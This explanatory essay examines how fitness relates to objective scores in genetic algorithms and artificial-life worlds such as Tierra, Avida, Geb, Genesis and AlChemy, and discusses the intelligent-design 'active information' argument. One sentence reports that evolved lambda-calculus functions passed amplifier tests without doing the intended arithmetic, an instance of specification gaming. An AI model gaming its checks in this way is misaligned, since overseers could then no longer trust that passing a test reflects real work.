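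Mutation can also outweigh selection when every improvement in f is easy to find. Dang and colleagues studied strings of n bits, where f is a weighted sum of the 1s and copying flips each bit with probability 1/n. Under proportional selection with a large population, the average score is very unlikely to fall below about half the maximum, so even a perfect string is copied only about twice on average. About 37% of copies have no mutations, so a perfect string leaves an average of about 0.74 exact copies of itself. The population can't keep strings that good, and the time needed to find the best one grows exponentially with n.

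Their remedy is to replace f with an exponential function of f. If f counts the 1s in a string, each additional 1 then multiplies the string's expected number of copies by more than 2.7, which is enough to make up for the mutations. The algorithm now finds the best string in time that grows only polynomially with n. The rescaling keeps the strings in the same order, so the best string is still the best, and it affects the search only by changing w.

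Whether parents' scores predict their descendants' scores varies from system to system. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes a search in which language-model agents devise training algorithms for other language models. In 26 of 50 pairs of parents kept in the same round, the parent with the lower score had the better best descendant, so scores predicted this outcome no better than chance. All these parents had already survived selection, though, so the comparison leaves out the poor candidates, for which scores may be more informative. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* similarly reports that, for coding agents that rewrite their own code, benchmark performance is an unreliable guide to an agent's potential for further improvement. It proposes judging an agent by the combined performance of its descendants instead.

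### What determines the course of evolution

Once w and the effects of the variation operators are known for every type in every population that might arise, knowing f does not help predict which types will spread. A program could replace the objective function and the selection scheme with a table of each candidate's expected copies in each possible population, and evolution would proceed in the same way. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models evolution in this form, using a reproductive fitness for each program and the probabilities that one program will design another. Harris notes that the theory makes no assumption about how people set the fitness.

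Both parts are necessary, because the type with the highest w does not always win. Suppose one type has w = 3 but half of its offspring carry fatal mutations, while another has w = 2 and only a tenth of its offspring do. The first type grows by a factor of 1.5 per generation and the second by 1.8. Harris describes the general effect, which biologists call "survival of the flattest". A population on a broad, low plateau of fitness can outgrow one on a high, narrow peak, because mutation soon moves offspring off the narrow peak.

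The objective score affects all this only as a cause of w, and it need not be the only one. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system of self-modifying coding agents that chooses parents roughly in proportion to their scores and in inverse proportion to the number of children they already have. *SePO* (2026), which evolves instructions for language models, uses a similar rule with an explicit formula. A parent's chance of selection is proportional to

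exp((s − s_max)/τ) × 1/(1 + c)^0.4

where s is its score, s_max is the highest score in the population, c is its number of children so far and τ is a scale based on the spread of the scores. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, because only differences between scores appear.

For scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, τ is 2. If none of the candidates has children yet, the candidate with f = 4 has an expected 1.82 copies in four draws. If it already has ten children and the others have none, it has only 0.97 expected copies and the candidate with f = 3 has 1.53, so the highest f no longer gives the highest w.

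Some selection schemes don't use a total score. One is lexicase selection, which *Benchmarking Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Parent Selection in Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (Zhang et al., 2026) includes in its survey of current methods. Lexicase selection takes the test cases in random order and, at each one, keeps only the remaining candidates that do best on it. Suppose programs A and B both pass tests 1 and 2, and program C passes only test 3. C is selected whenever test 3 comes first, which happens a third of the time. A and B share the other selections equally. Over three selections, all three programs have w = 1, although C passes half as many tests as A or B.

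At the other extreme, f may have no effect on w. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) mixes score-based selection with uniform selection, which gives every candidate the same chance regardless of score. With uniform selection alone, each of the four candidates would have w = 1 and the covariance would be zero, even if the program still computed f in every generation.

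Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, makes the same distinction between performance and fitness in general terms. If a performance function accounts for every influence on how common the types become, relative fitness, w, is performance divided by average performance. If something else also has an influence, w differs from this ratio, and only w still describes how common the types become.

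### What f is still needed to explain

This account may understate the importance of f. The table of expected copies doesn't explain why one candidate has w = 1.6 and another has w = 0.4. In a genetic algorithm, the first candidate has a higher w because it scored higher on f, a function that a programmer wrote. Without f, we would know which candidates spread but not what they were good at.

The Price equation can't resolve this objection, because a covariance does not identify causes. If the two best candidates happen to begin with a 1, then beginning with a 1 will covary with w even if the objective function does not depend on the first symbol. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield have dismissed the equation as a tautology. LaGatta (2022), in *The Mathematics of Evolution*, replies that nobody should expect a general theorem to explain anything by itself, and that the equation is useful for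 organising and interpreting data. The explanation must come from facts about the particular case, as it did with the hairy leaves.

In a genetic algorithm, f is one of those facts, and the programmer can test its influence by changing it and running the program again. It also applies to candidates that do not exist yet. The objective function and the selection scheme together determine the w of a new candidate that scores 5, whereas a list of the number of copies made at scores of 1 to 4 does not. The objection is therefore correct that f is needed to explain and predict w in these programs.

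A score does not always explain w. Even in a genetic algorithm, the scores can't be worked out from the number of copies alone. Two-way tournaments among candidates scoring 1, 2, 3 and 4 give the same expected copies, for one generation, as proportional selection among candidates scoring 1, 3, 5 and 7. In other populations, w has a different kind of explanation. In Avida, a simulated world of self-copying programs, programs that perform certain logical operations get more processing time and so copy themselves faster. Avida does not calculate a program's fitness during a run, so when Mirmomeni and colleagues applied the Price equation to it, they had to estimate w by taking programs out of the population and letting each one grow on its own.

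## Can a simulation evolve with no objective written into it?

Yes, adaptations have evolved in several simulated worlds, built since about 1990, where programs or artificial animals vary, reproduce and die without any function that scores them. The builders supplied different amounts at the start. Tom Ray wrote a working self-copier for Tierra, Larry Yaeger used a temporary objective score, and a team at Google began with random bytes.

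### Tierra

In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray describes the self-copying program from which every Tierra run starts. This "ancestor" is 80 instructions long, in a memory that holds about 60,000. To reproduce, it finds a marker at each end of itself, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, reserves a free block of that size and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The first copy takes 839 processor steps.

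One ancestor and its descendants soon fill 80% of the memory with about 375 programs and their unfinished offspring. From then on, a procedure called the reaper deletes the program at the top of a queue. A program moves up the queue as it ages and makes errors, and moves down when it completes either of two difficult instructions. A program's fitness, w, is the expected number of copies it finishes before it reaches the top.

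The best-known result is the appearance of parasites, which can start with a single flipped bit. The ancestor marks the beginning of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. If a mutation turns the first pattern into the second, the program calculates its length as 45 instead of 80, and its offspring lack the copying routine. But Tierra lets programs run, though not overwrite, each other's code. When one of these short programs calls the missing routine, the system searches the surrounding memory and usually finds a neighbour's.

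The parasite has w = 0 when it is alone in the memory. Among many ancestors, which are its hosts, it reproduces faster than they do because it has less to copy. As the hosts become scarce, its searches fail, these errors move it up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover. The two populations rise and fall in cycles.

Some of the programs with 79 instructions then resisted the parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite got around the resistance. "Hyper-parasites" contained code that made a parasite's processor copy the hyper-parasite instead, which drove the parasites to extinction. Programs with 61 instructions that could reproduce only next to similar programs appeared later, followed by 27-instruction "cheaters" that exploited this arrangement. The shortest self-copier that evolved had 22 instructions and needed 146 steps per copy, while the ancestor needed 5.75 times as many.

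Ray writes that the creatures "invent their own fitness functions", although what they change is one another's w, not an f.

Channon and Damper (2000), in *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*, are less impressed by the parasites. They point out that flipping one bit in the ancestor produces a parasite, and flipping a different bit produces a host that is immune to the parasite and makes it copy the host. Mutation could therefore produce these variants easily, though selection still determined whether they spread.

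### PolyWorld and Geb

Yaeger's PolyWorld simulates animals rather than bare programs. In *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, Yaeger describes them living on a flat plain where food grows. Each animal sees a strip of coloured pixels, which feeds into a neural network that controls seven actions, including eating, mating, fighting and moving. Genes set its size, strength, life span and network layout. Every action uses energy, as does the network itself, and an animal that runs out dies and becomes food. Two animals have a child if they overlap while both their mating neurons are sufficiently active.

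Yaeger used an objective score to keep early populations from dying out. It rewarded animals for eating, mating, moving, living out their full life span and dying with energy in reserve. Whenever the population fell below a minimum, the program added a random animal, a child of two high scorers or, rarely, the best animal so far. Once births alone could maintain the population, the score no longer affected which animals reproduced, and there was "no fitness function except survival".

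This makes PolyWorld a less clear example of evolution without a written objective than Tierra, because the temporary score f influenced which genes the self-sustaining population started with. But the score wasn't always necessary, since in some runs the first random population could already sustain itself. In other runs no population ever could, and Yaeger's accounts of behaviour leave those runs out.

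The behaviours that evolved depended on the world. Where the edges wrapped around and food was easy to find, a population of "frenetic joggers" ran straight ahead at full speed, always ready to eat and mate. Other animals, the "indolent cannibals", stayed close to their relatives, whom they mated with, fought and ate. Their colonies still formed when Yaeger removed the food that dead animals normally leave, so the main benefit was having mates nearby. The cannibals were most common in early versions, where parents did not have to give a child any of their own energy, and became rare once he changed this rule. Later animals slowed at food and fled or fought back when attacked. In the most recent run he describes, some circled food and followed other animals.

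These larger runs had more than 300 animals with up to about 200 neurons each, and 500 generations took about a week. Channon and Damper object that the networks also learn during an animal's life, and that there is little evidence of significant genetic change. They suggest a comparison run in which each newborn's network comes from random settings instead of inherited ones. Yaeger had not analysed the genetic differences between his species, so it isn't clear how much of the behaviour evolved.

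Geb, Channon's own world, has no learning, so this objection does not apply to it. It is a grid, usually 20 squares by 20, with at most one organism in each square. The first organisms all have the same genome, a single 0. Longer genomes, which arise through crossover, contain rules for growing a neural network with five possible actions: reproduce with the organism in front, kill it, turn clockwise, turn anticlockwise, or move forward. A child goes into the square beyond the partner or, if that square is full, replaces the partner.

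Geb has no food, energy, ageing or reaper. An organism disappears only when another organism kills it or replaces it with a child, so w depends almost entirely on what the neighbours do.

In every run that Channon and Damper report, the first species to dominate turned in tight circles while trying to kill and reproduce. Its members kept each other moving by sending signals from their networks to their neighbours. "Rebels" then evolved whose networks used the same signals to turn towards the circling organisms and attack them. Later shifts in the numbers of organisms reproducing and killing suggest that more species appeared, but Channon and Damper couldn't work out what those organisms were doing.

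### Replicators from random bytes

Ray wrote a replicator, and Yaeger and Channon made reproduction one of the available actions. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) did neither. They filled a "soup" with 2¹⁷ (131,072) programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The programming language is a variant of Brainfuck, which has only a handful of one-character commands. In this variant, a program reads and writes on the same tape that holds its code, so it can alter itself and the program it is paired with.

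The simulation repeatedly picks two programs at random, joins them end to end, runs the result, cuts it in half and returns both halves to the soup. It has no step that scores or copies programs, so copying happens only if the commands in the joined program happen to write one half over the other.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran simulations with no written objective, and self-replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs, or rounds of interaction. This could happen with or without random background mutations, because programs that rewrite themselves and each other already produce variation. They also report that no self-replicators arose in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, although they are possible in it. Leaving out an objective therefore doesn't guarantee that replicators will appear.

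The 40% refers to takeovers, which the team detected by compressing the soup, since a soup full of copies compresses to a much smaller file than random bytes do. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), by two of the original researchers and three others, separates the takeover from the first appearance of a replicator. Its detector runs a program next to random noise, runs the resulting copy next to fresh noise, and continues for five runs. After nine such trials, a program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes have been reproduced consistently.

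With this detector they could ask whether the soup is a good way to find replicators, compared with simply generating random programs.

| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Running the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
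| Random bytes, half of them commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 added to the commands | 94,000 |

The number 64 helps because it makes the reading and writing positions more likely to start 64 bytes apart, at the same place in each program.

If about one random program in 29 million is a replicator, a new soup of 131,072 programs has roughly a one in 220 chance of containing one. (This assumes that the 2024 version of the language is similar to the one tested in 2026.) Replicators present at the start therefore can't account for takeovers in 40% of runs.

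Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction between programs is not an unusually powerful way to search for replicators. The table supports this, but the faster methods depend on knowing which bytes are useful. The team also tried mutating programs gradually, at about the rate at which the soup changes them. This took 0.5 to 1.9 million programs with the best mixture of bytes. With all byte values equally likely, it took 200 to 950 million, which is 40 to 190 times as many as the soup needed. This fits Altenberg's point about genetic algorithms that a search does better than chance when its way of producing variants contains some knowledge of the problem.

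A replicator can take over only if programs interact, though. A process that generates or mutates each program separately may produce a replicator, but the replicator can't spread because it never meets another program. In a further experiment, Knierim and colleagues limited how far the soup could build up strings by combining pieces it had already copied. Replicators still appeared, but they could not take over. Natural selection in the soup begins only after the first replicator has appeared, because before that hardly any program leaves copies, so there are no lasting differences in w.

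### Selection without replicators

Dan Adler's stability-driven assembly model has no replicators. The simulation in *How Information Evolves* (Adler, 2026) begins with the letters A, B and C. In every generation, it adds five single letters and makes 100 random pairings, each joining two strings into a new one. It picks more common strings more often. Each string disappears after a fixed lifetime, which is 100 generations for ABCABA, 50 for ABA and ABC, 30 for AB and BC, and one for everything else.

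Long-lived strings accumulate. If ABC and CCC each form once per generation, there will be about 50 copies of ABC at any time and only one of CCC, so ABC is about 50 times as likely to be in the next pairing. When all strings have the same lifetime, the population stays about as varied as a mixture of 64 equally common strings. With unequal lifetimes, its variety falls to that of about 16 equally common strings, or about eight if the simulation recombines parts of strings instead of joining them whole.

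Adler also ran a version with simulated molecules, using a formula to estimate their lifetimes. Rings and each atom other than hydrogen increase the estimate, while electrical charge and flexible bonds reduce it. After 1,000 generations, the number of different compounds had fallen from more than 200 to about 50, and one compound made up about 54% of the population.

The paper presents this as evolution without a predefined fitness function, but in the simulation a function written by the programmer assigns each string a lifetime, which makes the lifetime very similar to f. Adler replies that modellers assign lifetimes by hand only for clarity, and that in nature they result from chemistry and the surroundings. The claim about nature is reasonable, but the simulations start from unequal lifetimes and show what follows from them. Tierra, by contrast, has no table listing how long each program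 will last.

The model also suggests that *reproductive* fitness may be too narrow a concept. A string like ABC doesn't produce other ABCs. New ABCs form when A meets BC or AB meets C, whether or not the population already contains one. If w counts only offspring, it is zero for ABC, even though ABC may be among the most common types in the population.

We can solve this by counting a string that survives into the next generation as one descendant of itself. If strings last 50 generations, 49 out of every 50 survive each generation, so w = 0.98, compared with w = 0 for strings that last one generation. w then covers persistence as well as reproduction, so selection can favour things that last without reproducing.

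Persistence alone is much weaker than reproduction, because survival can never raise w above 1. If a string forms once per generation and each copy lasts 50 generations, the number of copies levels off at 50. A single replicator with w = 2 exceeds 50 copies within six generations, and the number keeps growing until something limits it.

Inheritance is also weak. Lewontin's conditions include a resemblance between parents and offspring, but AB lasts for 30 generations while ABB, which contains it, lasts for only one. There is somewhat more resemblance in the chemical version, where atoms and rings add to the lifetime of any molecule that contains them. Adler (2026), in *Evolutionary Systems Thinking*, argues that this kind of selection needs no lineages, since identical strings can form independently, but accepts that the letter model does not by itself demonstrate open-ended evolution. The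 usual definition of w is too narrow for a process that sorts things by durability, but adaptations that build on earlier ones, as in Tierra, still need something to pass them on.

### How to detect adaptation without a score

In a genetic algorithm, the programmer can plot the objective function f and see whether it rises. An observer of a simulation without f needs some way to tell whether a type became common because it was well adapted or because it was lucky.

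Ray experimented by putting selected types together in an empty memory with mutation turned off. The 45-instruction parasite coexisted with the ancestor indefinitely but soon disappeared when placed with resistant 79-instruction programs. In another test, he started with hosts of 20 different lengths, and only the eight shortest remained after 30 million instructions. When he added the parasite, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's own.

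Channon and Damper describe a similar test by Sannier and Goodman, who in 1987 evolved programs in a world with two farms that had summer at different times. Some programs, the "farmers", stayed on one farm, while others, the "nomads", travelled between the two to arrive in time for each summer. When the researchers separated the groups, the farmers survived but the nomads died out, because a farm produced less food after a period of neglect.

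Unlike such experiments, the evolutionary activity statistics that Bedau and Packard introduced in 1992 don't require someone to notice an interesting type first. Every gene has a counter, which goes up by one each time an organism uses the gene. Offspring inherit the count with the gene, and a mutated gene starts again at zero. If each organism in a line uses a gene ten times in its life, the count reaches 300 after 30 generations. A harmful gene rarely gets that far because its carriers die out, so a high count suggests that the gene is useful.

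A gene's persistence only suggests that it is useful, since a useless gene can also last a long time through luck or because its carriers have other, useful genes. In 1998 Bedau, Emile Snyder and Packard therefore added a control called a neutral shadow. This is a second run with the same numbers of births, deaths and mutations at the same times, except that the program chooses at random who reproduces and who dies. In the shadow, the expected covariance between any trait and the number of offspring is zero. Activity beyond what the shadow produces is therefore evidence of selection, though it does not show what a gene is good for.

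### Why the novelty runs out

Bedau and his colleagues used these statistics to compare the fossil record with Echo, an artificial world designed by John Holland. Adaptive activity continued to grow in the fossil record, but in Echo it either was absent or levelled off.

Evolution in Tierra also levels off. When Ray repeated the same run with different random numbers, the programs stopped shrinking at a certain length, however long he let them run. That length was 22 instructions at the lowest and 27 or 30 in other runs. When he adjusted processor time so that length made no difference, most programs had between 80 and 90 instructions for hundreds of millions of steps. They then jumped to between 400 and 800 within one or two million steps, and he never saw them move to a substantially higher or lower range.

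By 2000, according to Channon and Damper, nobody had reported a new kind of phenomenon in Tierra for several years. Running it across a network of computers had not yet helped, and successors such as Avida and Cosmos had not produced significantly more impressive results. They blame the use of program code, because most random changes break it. In their view, Tierra's later improvements mostly repeated existing code or deleted unnecessary code. They acknowledge that the languages might be too limited, or that observers might fail to recognise novelty.

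Novelty can be difficult to define. In Adler's chemical simulation, a compound is novel if it was not among the starting fragments, even if it has dominated the population for hundreds of generations. The share of novel compounds stays above 80% while the number of different compounds collapses. That share can't show whether new compounds are still appearing.

Geb may be an exception. In 2001 Channon reported that its activity statistics, compared with a neutral shadow, put it in the same unbounded class as the fossil record. The result fits his explanation of why Tierra stalled, since he chose neural networks partly because they are less brittle than program code. But a finite run can only show that activity had not levelled off by the end, and Geb's later networks are too complicated to interpret, so it is hard to tell what the continuing activity consists of.

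## Does the designer's choice of world bring a goal back in?

Tierra's designer chose the size of its memory and wrote its rule for deleting programs. Yaeger set how much energy each action used in PolyWorld, and its cannibals became rare once parents had to give their children some energy. If a designer can change which types spread by changing the physics, the resources or the energy that actions use, choosing a world looks like another way of choosing an objective.

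The objection becomes harder to dismiss if we convert a genetic algorithm into a world. We remove the selection step, let the candidates copy themselves, and give each one energy in proportion to its objective score, f. High scorers then copy themselves faster, so the population evolves much as before. The programmer can say that this world has only physics and no fitness function, but the objective is still there, in the rule that allocates energy. Perhaps every world that supposedly has no objective contains one in the same way.

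### Criterion, goal and purpose

The objection conflates a selection criterion, a goal and a designer's purpose. A selection criterion is whatever determines which individuals leave copies, whether or not anyone wrote it down or wanted it. A goal is an outcome, specified or represented in advance, that a process is directed towards. The designer's purpose is what the designer hopes to get from the model, such as a better sorting program or an answer to a question about parasites.

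Suppose a biologist pours pond water into a tank of brine to find out which microbes survive. The biologist has a purpose and has set a criterion, salt tolerance, but has not specified an outcome, because whatever grows will answer the question. A wheat breeder who wants stalks 60 centimetres tall and sows seed only from the plants closest to that height does have a goal.

The builder's choice of rules therefore shows that a simulation has a criterion and that its builder had a purpose, but not that the simulation itself has a goal. The converted genetic algorithm may well have one, so we need a way to recognise a goal that doesn't depend on the programmer's terminology.

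One test is whether the criterion could be stated and computed without running the population. In the converted genetic algorithm, anyone can calculate f for a string before the run begins. Computing a parasite's success in Tierra requires running the population, because that success depends on how many hosts surround the parasite, and the number of hosts depends in turn on the parasites.

The test detects a written score, but a score need not describe any particular outcome, so the test doesn't show whether there is a goal. The answer can also be "partly", because a world may combine a few rewards that the builder can list in advance with many influences that nobody can.

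### A target phrase and a table of rewards

The "weasel" program by the biologist Richard Dawkins has an explicit goal, which is in the code before the run begins. The target is the line "Methinks it is like a weasel" from *Hamlet*, which has 28 characters from an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. A string's score depends on how many of its characters match the target, so anyone can compute it without a population.

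Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, analyse a version that locks every correct character in place and redraws the others at random. The chance that a particular character is still wrong after Q guesses is (26/27)^Q, so the chance of having the whole phrase is

(1 − (26/27)^Q)²⁸

After 100 guesses, the chance of having found the whole phrase is about 52%. If the program received feedback only on whether the entire phrase was right, 100 random guesses would have about one chance in 10³⁸ of including it. The difference comes from giving credit for part of the phrase.

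Avida is harder to classify. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, started each population with 3,600 copies of a program that could copy itself but perform no logic operations. Programs earned extra processing time, and so copied faster, if they performed any of nine logic operations on 32-bit strings. The two simplest each doubled a program's processing time, and the hardest, "equals" or EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU outputs a 1 wherever two input strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ, and a program that got a single bit wrong received no reward for it. Because the rewards multiply, a program that performs all nine operations gets about 34 million times as much processing time as a program of the same length that performs none.

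The team wrote this table of rewards in advance, and anyone can check a program against it in isolation, so the table is an objective score. It specifies outcomes, such as performing EQU, but nobody specified how a program should perform EQU. The table determines only part of w, because programs also differ in how efficiently they copy themselves, and each new program can destroy a neighbour by taking its place.

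Lenski and colleagues varied the rewards to see how much the simpler operations mattered:

| Operations rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the eight simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

EQU never evolved in the populations rewarded only for EQU, even though they tested more genotypes on average than those rewarded for everything (21.5 million against 12.2 million). Specifying the goal was not enough without rewards for simpler operations. No particular simpler operation was essential, though. EQU evolved at least once under each of 36 reward schemes that left out one or two of these rewards, with ten populations per scheme.

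The populations also did not progress steadily towards EQU. In the lineage the team studied most closely, EQU appeared after 111 genetic changes, 18 of which were harmful when they occurred. The change just before EQU disabled one of the simplest operations and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that change, EQU disappeared.

"The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features" anticipates the complaint that rewarding simpler operations "stacked the deck", and replies that evolutionary theory requires exactly this, because complex features build on simpler ones that were already useful. This is a good answer to someone who doubts that complex features can evolve gradually, but it doesn't answer the objection about hidden objectives. A bacterium that digests a new sugar gains energy because of the sugar's chemistry, whereas a program that performs the logic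 operation EQU gains processing time because the researchers chose to reward it.

### Scores without a destination

In 2011 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley described novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm with a written criterion but no target. Suppose a simulated robot has to get out of a maze. Scoring robots by how close they end up to the exit would reward a robot for driving into a dead end separated from the exit by a wall. Novelty search instead keeps an archive of places that earlier robots reached, and scores a robot higher the further it ends up from the nearest of them. A robot that enters the same dead end as many others scores badly, however close it is to the exit. In their experiments, novelty search solved a deceptive maze much more reliably than selection for closeness to the exit did.

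The result of the test is mixed here, because the programmer can state the rule before the run but can't compute a robot's score without the archive. The same robot will score lower once others have been to the same place. Lehman and Stanley wanted robots to get out of the maze, but their rule doesn't mention the exit. Their choice of what to compare still affected what evolved, because an algorithm that compared the robots' speeds instead of their final positions would have produced a variety of speeds.

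Genesis is a more recent attempt to do without fitness. *Genesis* (Sharma, 2026) describes the system as having "no scalar fitness, no designer-specified objectives". According to a companion paper, *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (Sharma, 2026), 512 agents live on a grid of simulated chemicals. At first they also receive a conventional score based on how quickly they acquire energy, but the program reduces the score's weight to zero over 2,000 generations.

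Several other rules affect survival. Every genome has a metabolic cost, and the program rejects offspring whose cost is too high. Part of the cost depends on length, and that part is eight times as large for a genome four times as long. A regulator adjusts the limits to keep between 70% and 90% of the population viable. If the population becomes too uniform, the program brings back old genotypes from an archive. It chooses survivors by Pareto dominance on measures of energy efficiency, resource acquisition and stability of interactions. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

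Sharma argues that the metabolic cost is a constraint and not a fitness signal, because no part of the program is designed to minimise it. This is reasonable, since an agent passes whether it is just below the limit or far below it. But the argument doesn't cover the dominance rule, which favours agents that do better on measures the designer chose. Programmers commonly use Pareto dominance for problems with several objectives, and Sharma cites a textbook on such problems when introducing the rule. Genesis has no single f, and its criterion doesn't specify a final outcome, but somebody partly wrote that criterion in advance.

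In seven of 12 runs, evolution remained active after the conventional score was gone. Sharma counts a run as active if typically at least a tenth of the changes to genomes last more than 500 generations. With only 12 runs, the true success rate could be from about 30% to 80%. Genesis did significantly better than four comparison methods, including novelty search. Removing either the regulator or the archive raised the failure rate from 42% to more than 90%, so the activity depended on components that the designer had added.

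In every successful run, a measure of the complexity of the agents' behaviour levelled off between 140 and 155. Sharma then let agents release a lasting chemical into their surroundings, hoping that a changing environment would increase complexity further. In a control condition, agents used the same energy but no chemical appeared. Complexity did not grow in either condition over ten runs of 50,000 generations each.

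The later work is preliminary. Its agents have a different kind of genome, which builds a neural network, and they showed signs of growing complexity in tests with two random seeds over 500 generations and four seeds over 5,000. In a further set of tests, which used one seed, the networks grew from about 52 nodes to 467. This design also uses "fitness sharing" to protect new kinds of network from "fitter incumbents", so it seems to use some measure of fitness again.

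### An objective inside the soup

In *Prebiotic Functional Programs*, Vimal, Mathis and colleagues (2025) deliberately put an objective inside a world that has no scoring step. They used AlChemy, an artificial chemistry that Fontana and Buss introduced in 1992. Its "molecules" are small functions written in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. The simulation repeatedly picks two functions at random and applies one to the other. If this produces a result, the simulation adds it to the population and removes a randomly chosen function.

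To steer the soup, the researchers added functions called amplifiers. Each tests for a behaviour they wanted, such as returning 5 when given 2 and 3. When an amplifier meets a function that passes, it outputs copies of that function. If the function fails, the amplifier outputs itself, so the test stays in the soup.

In one experiment, the team seeded the starting soup with a few copies of the successor function, which adds 1 to a number. When successors made up more than 0.16% of the soup and amplifiers at least 10%, successors exceeded a fifth of the population after a million collisions in half of the runs, but they never did so without amplifiers.

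The team also tried to obtain functions that were not in the soup at the start. The successor function emerged reliably from three basic building blocks when its amplifiers were present. But in 1,000 soups with only these building blocks, addition appeared just once and disappeared before it could multiply. It appeared much more often when the team added a fourth building block, which helps turn successor into addition, and included amplifiers for both functions. As in Avida, rewarding a simpler function helped the more complex one emerge.

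Vimal and colleagues describe their method as working "without constructing an explicit external fitness function", but they also say that the programmer specifies the desired behaviour. Anyone can check whether a function adds 2 and 3 correctly without running the soup, so the amplifier's test is an objective score, and it specifies an outcome. This is true even though the score is applied within the population instead of at the selection step, and copying happens through ordinary interactions in the soup. Some functions passed the tests without doing the intended arithmetic, which is an instance of specification gaming.

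The cases differ in how much of the criterion someone can compute in advance and in whether it specifies an outcome:

| System | Computable without running the population? | Specifies an outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Weasel | Yes | Yes, one phrase |
| AlChemy with amplifiers | The tests are, but not which functions will meet them | Yes, an arithmetical function |
| Avida | The task rewards are, but not the rest of w | Yes, nine logic operations |
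| Genesis | In part | No, only directions of improvement |
| Novelty search | No, although the rule can be stated | No |
| Tierra | No | No |

### Active information

The mathematician and philosopher William Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks offer a mathematical version of the objection. Dembski is known for defending intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of having been made by an intelligent agent. Dembski and Marks ask how much better a search does than blind guessing, and where the improvement comes from.

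Let p be the probability that a random guess hits the target, and let q be the probability that the search finds it. The "active information" of the search is

log₂(q/p)

This information is measured in bits, and each bit doubles the chance of success. Their example is a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. Eight different guesses have 8 chances in 100,000 of opening it. If we know that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain, and the chance rises 32-fold to 8 in 3,125. Knowing that the digits are even therefore provides log₂ 32, or five, bits. If the digits are in fact all odd, a search that tries only even digits will never succeed.

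For the weasel phrase, p = 1/27²⁸, or about one in 10⁴⁰. A search that is certain to succeed has q = 1, so its active information is 28 × log₂ 27, or about 133 bits. Felsenstein (2009), in *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else*, gets 124 bits by comparing the number of tries needed, about 10⁴⁰ for a blind search and about 728 for one version of Dawkins's program. His figure is lower by log₂ 728, or roughly nine bits, because 728 blind guesses are already about 728 times as likely to succeed as one.

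Dembski and Marks infer that the information must come from outside the search. In their view it "results from the action of the programmer", who has built knowledge of the problem into the algorithm, so evolutionary algorithms do not create new information. Their paper doesn't mention intelligent design, but Felsenstein quotes Dembski saying elsewhere that the paper argues for it. In a later paper, *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks ask where a successful search gets the assistance it needs. Dembski was still applying the idea to the origins of life in January 2026, according to Intelligent Design the Future's *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026).

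The argument draws on the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the basic theorem, all search algorithms that never test the same candidate twice, including blind search, perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a set of candidates. An algorithm can do better on a particular problem only if it suits that problem.

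### Where the help comes from

In *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström had already answered an earlier version of the argument, which Dembski made in a 2002 book. Häggström shows that averaging over all possible fitness functions amounts to giving each DNA sequence a random fitness, independent of the others. He compares the theorem to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled deck spread face down on a table. No method of turning over the cards is better than any other, because seeing some cards doesn't help you locate the ace among the rest.

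The theorem is correct, but its assumption about fitness is false for living things. If it were true, changing one letter of a healthy person's DNA would be as bad as assembling a whole new genome at random, and given the human mutation rate, nobody would be alive. Similar sequences tend to have similar fitness, which Häggström sees as an instance of like causes having like consequences.

Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, respond to a later paper that Dembski and Marks wrote with Winston Ewert. They don't dispute its theorems, but they do dispute the conclusions drawn from them (*Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them*, The Panda's Thumb, 2015). Their example is a simple organism with a DNA sequence of 1,000 bases. Each base can change in three ways, so the sequence has 3,000 neighbours that differ from it by one base. In each generation, the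 organism moves to the fittest neighbour if that neighbour is fitter than its present sequence.

Suppose the target is the fittest sequence. An organism that starts at a random sequence will be at the target after one step if it started there or next to it. This makes success 3,001 times as likely as with one random guess, which is about 11.6 bits of active information. The calculation holds for any set of fitnesses without ties, even if nobody chose them.

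This part of the reply is weaker than it looks, because the organism has compared 3,001 sequences, and a blind search that drew 3,001 at random and kept the fittest would do as well. English also simulated such organisms on a completely random fitness surface and found that they typically got stuck at sequences fitter than 99.98% of the others. The best of 5,000 random draws would be about that good. The example does show that some active information can come simply from trying many variants and keeping the best.

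Smooth fitness surfaces make a much larger difference. If each step could correct one wrong base, the organism could reach the target from any starting point in 1,000 steps, and the search would cover about three million sequences. Three million random draws would almost certainly miss the target, because there are 4¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰²) possible sequences.

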